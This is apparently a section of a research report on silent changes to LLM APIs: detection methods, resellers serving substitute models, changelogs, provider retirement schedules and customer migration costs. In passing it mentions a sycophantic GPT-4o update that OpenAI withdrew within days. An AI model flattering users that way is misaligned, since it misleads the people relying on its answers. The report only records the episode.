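Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates for each token. A log probability is the logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and increasingly negative for less likely ones. The method has five steps:

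1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token.
2. Repeat the request many times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences. The result is S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages in the two periods and n is the number of tokens.
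5. Run a permutation test: pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate S, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in the first week, and −0.54 and −1.10 in the second. The differences are 0.04 and 0.10, so S is 0.07. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.07, the p-value is 0.003, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

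The researchers tested the method on 290 variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made the variants by training the models a little further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Requests in each round | Accuracy | Cost of hourly rounds for a year |
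|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, one token back | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Comparing the text of answers | 25 prompts, 50 tokens back from each | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so the clearest overall advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra test needed one in 16 and the text comparison needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA add-ons, which alter a model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

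### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model at one host.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
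| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 endpoints, 34 involved models with published weights. The host decides how to run these models, so their behavior can change even though anyone can keep a copy of the original weights.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

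The zero for OpenAI is mildly reassuring, especially because the sample included the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. But the researchers counted only large shifts, in which S between one day and the next was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The sample did not include Anthropic's or Google's own services.

Many providers also don't return log probabilities. On the gateway OpenRouter, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt and return stored values.

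### Testing without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A model gives each token a raw score. If two tokens' scores differ by d, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(d/T). With a difference of 0.01, the ratio is 1.01 at temperature 1, so the tokens are almost equally likely, but at temperature 0.001 it is about 22,000. Tokens with exactly equal scores are equally likely at any temperature. Near temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can therefore break a tie and make one token almost certain to be chosen over the other. Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding creates some, and noise from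 server load can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

The researchers looked for border inputs by sending large numbers of one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They chose five, recorded 50 answers to each as a reference, and sent each one three times at every later check. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers will still give three identical answers in a quarter of checks, but five such prompts will all do so in only about one check in 1,000.

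On the altered open models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best of the other text-only methods reached 0.88 and cost $67.

B3IT found border inputs on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight showed a change that lasted at least four days. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, a different model about twice the size. Two more changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other hosts, may have been similar swaps, since Together AI had recorded a redirect for that model six days earlier. The other five have no known explanation.

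B3IT doesn't work if the provider hides a model's reasoning, because the first token the model produces is then out of sight.

### Resellers that may serve a different model

Change detection compares a model's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so it won't help a customer who got the wrong model from the start. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers.

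The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers with a fingerprinting method, which compares each endpoint's answers to set questions with the answers known models give. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" looked like the full GPT-4o, so not every mismatch pointed to a cheaper substitute.

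A mismatch is strong evidence of a swap, but not proof. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. A match also doesn't guarantee the same quality. At all three resellers, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google. A reseller's customer could easily report a flaw to a developer whose model never produced it.

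A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that uses a local copy of the named model to measure how unlikely each answer is. Honest hosts choose different temperatures and default prompts, which shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test corrects for this shift before counting outliers. At each of 26 apparently honest endpoints, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

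The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, a swap that matters a great deal to pinned customers. In one setting it never detected a 10% swap of this kind. It also requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

### What an alarm leaves open

Log-probability tracking and B3IT detect a change but not its cause. A new safety instruction in the system prompt, a different type of chip and a cheaper model can all set off the same alarm. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted numbers to text. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters to a particular product, so the customer still has to run its own tests, much as it would before moving to a new version.

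A check that finds no difference is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. A biology classifier that blocks certain questions will not affect the answer to "x". Faults that affect few requests are easy to miss. When Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, an hourly test request would have been misrouted about once every five days.

Even a large, well-documented change in a model's behavior may be due to a change of version. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this drop as having happened with no change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared two explicitly different versions, so the drop is not evidence that a pinned model changed.

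### Silent fixes and reproducible results

Providers have good reasons to change a pinned model's safeguards without notice. If someone finds a way to get weapons instructions from a model, the provider can't wait for thousands of customers to test a fix, and a detailed announcement would help anyone trying to get around the fix.

But the same fix can invalidate other people's measurements. For example, a July 2026 study of how often Claude Fable 5 refused biology questions would have been out of date once Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August. Anthropic once told customers in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change", which is a broader promise than it makes now.

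A public changelog would resolve much of this conflict, because a provider can say that it has tightened its cybersecurity classifier without explaining how the classifier works. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose. Eight had a public changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) recorded changes in existing models' behaviour, and only two flagged safety-relevant changes. The paper proposes that providers log every change to system prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components within a fixed period.

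With such a log, a customer could match an alarm to a dated entry and tell whether the change was a safety patch, a hardware update or a new model, as Together AI's changelog made possible. The customer would also know which earlier results to check again.

A log would not prove that its entries are true or complete. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The host Replicate comes closest. It labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. Mathematical proofs can also show that an answer came from a particular model, but one system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Independent monitoring could reveal changes missing from a log, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid or may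 discourage outside benchmarking.

A log also wouldn't let anyone repeat an old experiment. That would require the provider to keep the old classifiers and prompts available, and an attacker could then ask for the version from before the fix.

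## How providers retire a model and what retirement cannot reach

A patch can suppress a flaw while customers stay pinned to a snapshot, but only retirement forces them off it. The developer announces that it will stop running the snapshot, usually recommends a replacement, and sets a shutdown date. The model normally works as before until that date. Afterward, requests that name it usually fail, which breaks the products of customers who have not migrated.

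Providers call a model "deprecated" once they have announced its retirement, but it still works at that stage. OpenAI emails customers who use the model and adds it to a public list, and software can look up the shutdown date through the API. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises an email only to customers of its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. The emails can contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces one from 2026 with a correction that `text-embedding-3-small` was not being retired after all.

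On Anthropic's API, a request for a retired model returns error 404 (not found), so the ticket sorter described earlier would stop sorting. The failure can also affect people who never dealt with the developer. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for building automated workflows, that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Those users had to choose a replacement model themselves.

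### How much notice customers get

| Models | Stated minimum | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | Six months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | Three months | `gpt-image-2`: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much less, such as two weeks | `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
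| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| Google, stable | Google lists a date before which it won't retire the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 |

OpenAI's specialised variants include models tuned for chat, coding or long research tasks. All its minimum notice periods have an exception for safety or compliance. In an August 2026 version of its policy, *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. The November version keeps the exception but omits that wording.

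Anthropic now gives much less notice before retiring a model. In August 2025, an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page still gave six months as the general rule, and customers of Claude Opus 3 got 189 days. Every notice period since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing each model's earliest possible retirement date, typically a year after release, long before it gives notice. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will be available until at least 22 September 2027. The company says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones.

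Google's notice periods vary widely. In 2026, customers of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days' notice, while customers of three Google video models had 15. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google gave 29 days' notice for two of them on 2 November. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model, and on 1 December gave two weeks' notice of its retirement.

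The length of the notice makes a large difference to exposure. In the earlier example, a flaw spoiled 1,000 outputs a day at full traffic, and half of the remaining calls moved to the fixed version every 60 days. If the provider had announced the retirement on the day of the fix, the number of flawed outputs after the fix would have been:

| Notice | Flawed outputs after the fix |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 12,900 |
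| 60 days | 43,300 |
| 92 days | 56,700 |
| 180 days | 75,700 |
| No shutdown | 86,600 |

This assumes that customers don't speed up as the deadline approaches. Short notice also leaves them less time to test a replacement.

Providers rarely announce a model's retirement on the day they release a better one. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 but did not announce Sonnet 4.5's retirement until 30 September, and shut it down on 30 November. Customers on Sonnet 4.5 therefore had no deadline for most of the time that both models were available.

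### Retired names that still work

A pinned name can keep working after the provider stops serving the model it referred to. Until 8 October 2026, `gemini-3.5-flash` was the name of a specific stable model. Since that date, Google has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the same day, Google redirected `gemini-3.7-flash`, which was eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, it has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices.

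Redirecting an old model name to a newer model removes any flaw in the old weights from every product at once, without an outage. But customers who ignored the notice, like alias users, may end up on a model they have never tested. Google warned that the switch from 2.5 Pro changed the API's format and removed sampling settings, so some products may need new code anyway. A company tracing an old error also has to know when Google redirected each name, because its own code will still show the old name.

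On standard deployments in Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer can switch to a new version when Microsoft makes it the default, switch when the old one retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the product stops working at retirement. Microsoft does not automatically upgrade customers who have reserved computing capacity. Amazon Bedrock never moves customers to a new model automatically.

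### Different shutdown dates on different clouds

Two clouds can retire the same snapshot months apart. The Azure dates below come from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, and the Bedrock dates come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

| Snapshot | Developer's own API | Cloud host | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 16 months later |
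| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 | 5 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 4 months later |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | Azure, 6 February 2027 | 2 months later |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 14 January 2027 | Azure, 1 October 2026 | 3½ months earlier |

If Sonnet 4.5 had the flaw in the example and a steady tenth of the calls went through Bedrock, Bedrock would return another 12,900 flawed outputs in the 129 days it kept the model available after Anthropic's own shutdown.

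AWS generally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model that joined Bedrock before 7 September 2026. After the first three months, the developer may raise the price, which gives customers a reason to leave before the deadline. Newer models get either six months' or 45 days' notice under AWS's *Model lifecycle*. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's own terms.

Azure's standard schedule is easier to predict. A generally available model closes to new customers after 12 months and retires after 18, though some retire sooner. Microsoft reminds customers at least 60 days before retirement and grants no extensions. Closing a model to new customers early stops new products from picking up its flaws, but doesn't help anyone already pinned to it. Bedrock closes models to new customers when the notice period begins, and Google Cloud does so one month before retirement.

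Microsoft waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to choose the official replacement, because a better model may appear in the meantime. On OpenAI's list, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 changed from `gpt-5.6-sol` in August to `gpt-6.1-sol` by November.

One company can also publish different retirement schedules for the same model on different services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asks why the Gemini API lists no shutdown date for that model while Google Cloud lists 20 October 2026. Providers sometimes postpone a retirement, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that an image model's date moved from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027.

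### GPT-4o's long retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. Its final retirement will have taken almost a year on OpenAI's own services:

| Date | What stops |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for most users |
| 17 February 2026 | The API alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` |
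| 31 March 2026 | Two older snapshots on Azure's standard deployments, which move to GPT-5.1 |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT for business and education customers |
| 1 October 2026 | The newest snapshot on Azure |
| 23 October 2026 | `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` in OpenAI's API |
| 14 January 2027 | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` in OpenAI's API |
| 1 October 2027 | Fine-tuned versions on Azure |

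OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, and said that nothing would change in the API for the time being. Companies could therefore still build products on GPT-4o, although anyone who read only the headlines that month could have concluded that it was gone.

OpenAI announced the API shutdowns in three separate notices. It announced the end of the alias on 18 November 2025, three months ahead, which fitted the rules because the alias was a chat variant. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI considered the model a legacy system with relatively little API use. Customers of the May 2024 snapshot got six months' notice, from 22 April to 23 October 2026. For the last two snapshots, OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown.

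OpenAI's deprecation page does not explain why the last notice was so short. GPT-4o was not a preview, and the page doesn't class the two snapshots as specialised variants or say that safety or compliance required a faster retirement. The policy included the six-month minimum in August, before the notice, and in November, after it. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini got the same three months on the same day, so the reason probably wasn't specific to GPT-4o. In late November endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software support ends, still listed 14 January for GPT-4.1.

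Downstream services also set their own retirement dates. RWTH Aachen, a German university, offers its members a choice of language models. RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Default Model Update* (2026) gave users 12 days' notice that GPT-4o would become unavailable on 31 March, even to those who called it with an API key. OpenAI's own API was still due to offer the model for more than nine months.

### Withdrawing a flawed model early

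OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model faster than usual. Microsoft calls this an emergency retirement and allows it for security or compliance problems. An ordinary flaw, such as frequently misreading tables, might not meet either company's conditions.

In its list of retirements from October 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI attributes some to declining use, reliability or a simpler choice of models, and none to a flaw. Two episodes described earlier come closer to a withdrawal over a flaw. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but this was a rollback in ChatGPT, where an older version was ready to replace it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, when the US government reacted to a gap in the model's cybersecurity safeguards, but restored it within three weeks.

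Fable 5's suspension shows how fast a developer can take a model offline when it has to. But the model had been out for only three days, so few products could have depended on it. Cutting off a two-year-old snapshot overnight would break far more products, and for most flaws the outage would probably do more harm than the bad answers. A provider can often reduce the harm by patching the model first and retiring it on the usual schedule.

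Regulators can also order a withdrawal. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a formal dialogue and, for the riskiest models, accept binding promises from the developer instead.

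The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that November were a much milder step than ordering a model off the market. That power is poorly suited to everyday errors, since the Commission may use it only where "necessary and appropriate". It also covers only the EU, so a developer could block EU customers and keep serving the same snapshot elsewhere.

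### Models that outlast their shutdown date

Some customers can pay to keep using a retired model. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity, or computers reserved for them, to run a model after its shutdown date. AWS also lets customers arrange continued access privately with the model's developer. Neither company's policy page gives the number of customers who do this or how long they keep the model. A flawed snapshot could therefore disappear from the public list while a large customer still uses it, and outsiders could not calculate how much it is used in total.

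Fine-tuned versions can also outlast their base model. OpenAI stops both on the same day, but Azure keeps fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o snapshot running until 1 October 2027, a year after the base model's scheduled retirement. A flaw in the base model may well survive in them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. Making them available would help researchers repeat old experiments, but it would also bring back the old flaws.

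Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the hardest to retire. AWS removed several of Meta's Llama 3.2 models from Bedrock in July 2026, which ended access for customers who used them there. A company that had downloaded the same weights could keep running them on its own computers. Meta could delete its download page, publish a corrected version or warn users, but it could not erase copies already downloaded. It would not know whom to warn, because a downloaded model can run without further contact with its developer.

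Each copy can also have descendants. Ma and colleagues traced more than 98,000 published models to 161 base models. Removing a flawed base model would leave all of its descendants in place. An EU order could likewise stop a developer from distributing the weights, but the copies would remain on other people's machines.

This permanence is also why some customers choose open weights. When RWTH Aachen dropped GPT-4o, it made OpenAI's open-weight model `gpt-oss-120b` the default. A developer cannot make a customer give up such a model by a particular date, and cannot change its weights without the customer's knowledge. But whoever runs the model has to find out about its flaws and replace it when necessary.

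Replacing an open-weight model could be slow once many companies depend on it. The Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies' systems would take years, The Record reported in November 2026. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They were worried about security and dependence on China rather than ordinary flaws, and their estimate was not a measurement. But a company that had to remove such a model because of a flaw would face much of the same work, and no shutdown date would force it to start.

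## How late customers migrate and what it costs them

A shutdown date forces customers off an old model, but many change their software only after the model stops working. The best evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and record each change as a "commit", usually with a short message.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages combined a retired model's name with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or API services that had already shut down.

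Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the provider's announcement. Two researchers read 300 of the matched commits and found that only 62% were migrations away from the model. Many of the others updated a list of models or moved a project *to* the model. These false matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of late migrations to an estimated 82%.

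Only 9% of late changes came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late for both the first retirement and subsequent ones, though the subsequent migrations came sooner after the shutdown.

### How many products actually broke

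The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs of a product in use. Another 45% were planned changes whose commit messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, roughly a third of all genuine migrations fixed a product after its model had shut down. The true share may be higher, since developers don't always describe the problem in the commit message.

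The sample also leaves out projects that never migrated, and counting them would raise the late share. It misses projects that keep the model's name in a setting outside their code, too, because they can switch without a commit. These are probably better organised than most, so counting them might lower the late share.

In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the product had hidden the error from its users by presenting it as an ordinary result. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If a product handles errors this badly, shutting down a flawed model can replace occasional wrong answers with constant ones.

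Developers named a dated snapshot as the cause in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations, though others may have pinned a model without mentioning it. An alias such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which covers only one version, stops working when that version retires, so avoiding dated names would not have prevented many of these migrations.

### Whether longer notice helps

After the correction for false matches, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, had the smallest share of late migrations, and its customers had a year's notice. The table lists uncorrected figures for each retirement.

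| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
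| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% (13% elsewhere in the paper) |

Using a statistical model, Kim estimates that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65%. But this result seems to depend heavily on the Assistants API. For the four retirements with about six months' notice, 80% of commits were late, not much below the 86% for the five with 60 to 76 days' notice.

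The Assistants API figure is also too low. OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026, about a month before the study's data end, so many late migrations had not happened yet. If only 27% of late changes come within the first month, as in the whole sample, the final share would be nearer 37%, still far below the share for any other retirement in the table. Leaving the service also meant rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may have made developers plan earlier. Even so, a year's notice probably helps, but the case for giving six months' notice rather than two is weak.

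A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers migrate. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and from February to July developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model. By contrast, in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, such commits rose to 25 times their earlier weekly level.

### Leaving a model that still works

The GitHub study covers models that stopped working, so it does not measure how fast customers leave a flawed model that still runs. Those customers could well leave more slowly, because they don't get the errors that force someone to act when a model stops working. Most stay satisfied, including some who never trigger the flaw, and there may be no deadline for switching yet. But a customer that loses money on every misread invoice may leave within days.

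Suppose customers migrate at roughly the pace of the late repairs, with 55% of those remaining moving every three months. Half of the remaining customers would then move about every 78 days. In the earlier example, where a flaw spoils 1,000 outputs a day at full traffic, this would produce about 113,000 flawed outputs after the fix, compared with 86,600 if half moved every 60 days. This estimate is only an illustration because the study counts projects rather than calls and includes only projects that eventually moved.

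Usage data give a mixed picture of how long customers stay on old models. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, based its *State of AI Engineering* on records from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, 22% of these customers still used GPT-4o, which was almost two years old and the most common model in the recorded requests. Nineteen percent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its successor had come out the month before. These percentages count organisations, however, so one that sends an old model a few test requests counts as much as one that depends on it.

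Customers moved much faster on Vercel's gateway, where they can change models by editing a setting. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, although the older versions remained available.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found similar turnover on OpenRouter, another gateway. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. But demand for 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived. The researchers describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young companies and start-ups, which may find switching easier than a bank or an insurer.

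Customers sometimes go back to an older model by choice. Augment Code's *Developers are choosing older AI models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.0's share of requests to the company's coding tool rose from 23% to 37% in one week of autumn 2025, while the newer Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 66% to 52%. A single week just after a release is weak evidence of a long-run trend, but it shows that some customers see a new version as an alternative rather than a replacement.

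None of these sources gives the share of all API traffic that goes to outdated models. Data from the big gateways probably overstates how fast customers in general switch models, because gateways make switching easy.

### What a migration involves

In code, most migrations are small. Kim sorted them by type of application, and the table gives the median for each.

| Application | Commits | Files changed | Lines added | Made after shutdown |
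|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or tool user | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the customer has to train a new version on a new base model. Developers edited source code in 94% of all migrations, which Kim takes as a sign that the program itself contained the model's name. They had to change three or more files in 26%. The 94% probably overstates how many products keep the name in their source code, since those that keep it elsewhere may leave no commit when they migrate.

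Companies also spend time testing and rewriting prompts, which counts of lines of code mostly don't capture. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at Tursio, a company whose search tool turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio had built the tool on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of Tursio's tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

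The failures stopped Tursio's automated release process, even though those scores sound high. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting steps that the old model had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview also returned answers in the wrong format or added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not read. Tursio expanded its instructions from a few lines to a page before GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months. After the company had built a set of 110 test questions and a fixed procedure, it could do one in a couple of weeks.

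Other studies also find that prompts tuned for one model often work less well on another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, report that a reused prompt often does substantially worse than one optimised for the new model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models with system prompts optimised for one another. On average, using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the model's original prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), only one of seven optimised prompts improved the performance of all seven other models.

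But customers do not always need a new prompt. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried rewriting the prompt by hand and with two automated tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the original.

Choosing the model was harder. Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. It then rejected both of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not reliably produce the XML format the product needed. It rejected three others because it could not be confident that they answered more accurately than Claude 3 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow. Verint also had three people grade 146 answers together to find out how far it could trust its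 automated scoring. They sometimes disagreed about what counted as correct, and one misread a question about welfare benefits.

Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks involving files. Qwen3-32B was cheaper and faster, and the researchers estimated that its accuracy in answering questions was 6 to 10 percentage points higher. Verint might therefore have gained by moving earlier. But it has more than a dozen products that use language models, and about once a year it must migrate every product built on a retiring model.

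### Regressions behind a better average

A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on tasks a customer depends on. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test items, 50 times each. They counted an item as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

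| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Items clearly better | Items clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
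| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On the instruction test, GPT-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.4 on 34 of 300 items and clearly worse on 25. A company that saw only the overall gain of 1.9 points would not know about the 25 items that got worse, and its product might depend on them.

Much of the damage can be in the format of an answer. When Xu and Wu used a scoring method that tolerates small differences in format, GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 3.9 points on the instruction test shrank to 0.04. A person reading the answers might not notice a decline, but the ticket sorter described earlier expects exactly one word and might not recognise "Category: Hardware" if the new model wrote that instead.

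Running each test once isn't enough to find such regressions. The study found 202 clear regressions across its nine comparisons, which included a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a single run of every item, only 87 of them showed up as a right answer turning wrong, along with 88 other apparent regressions that the 50 runs did not confirm.

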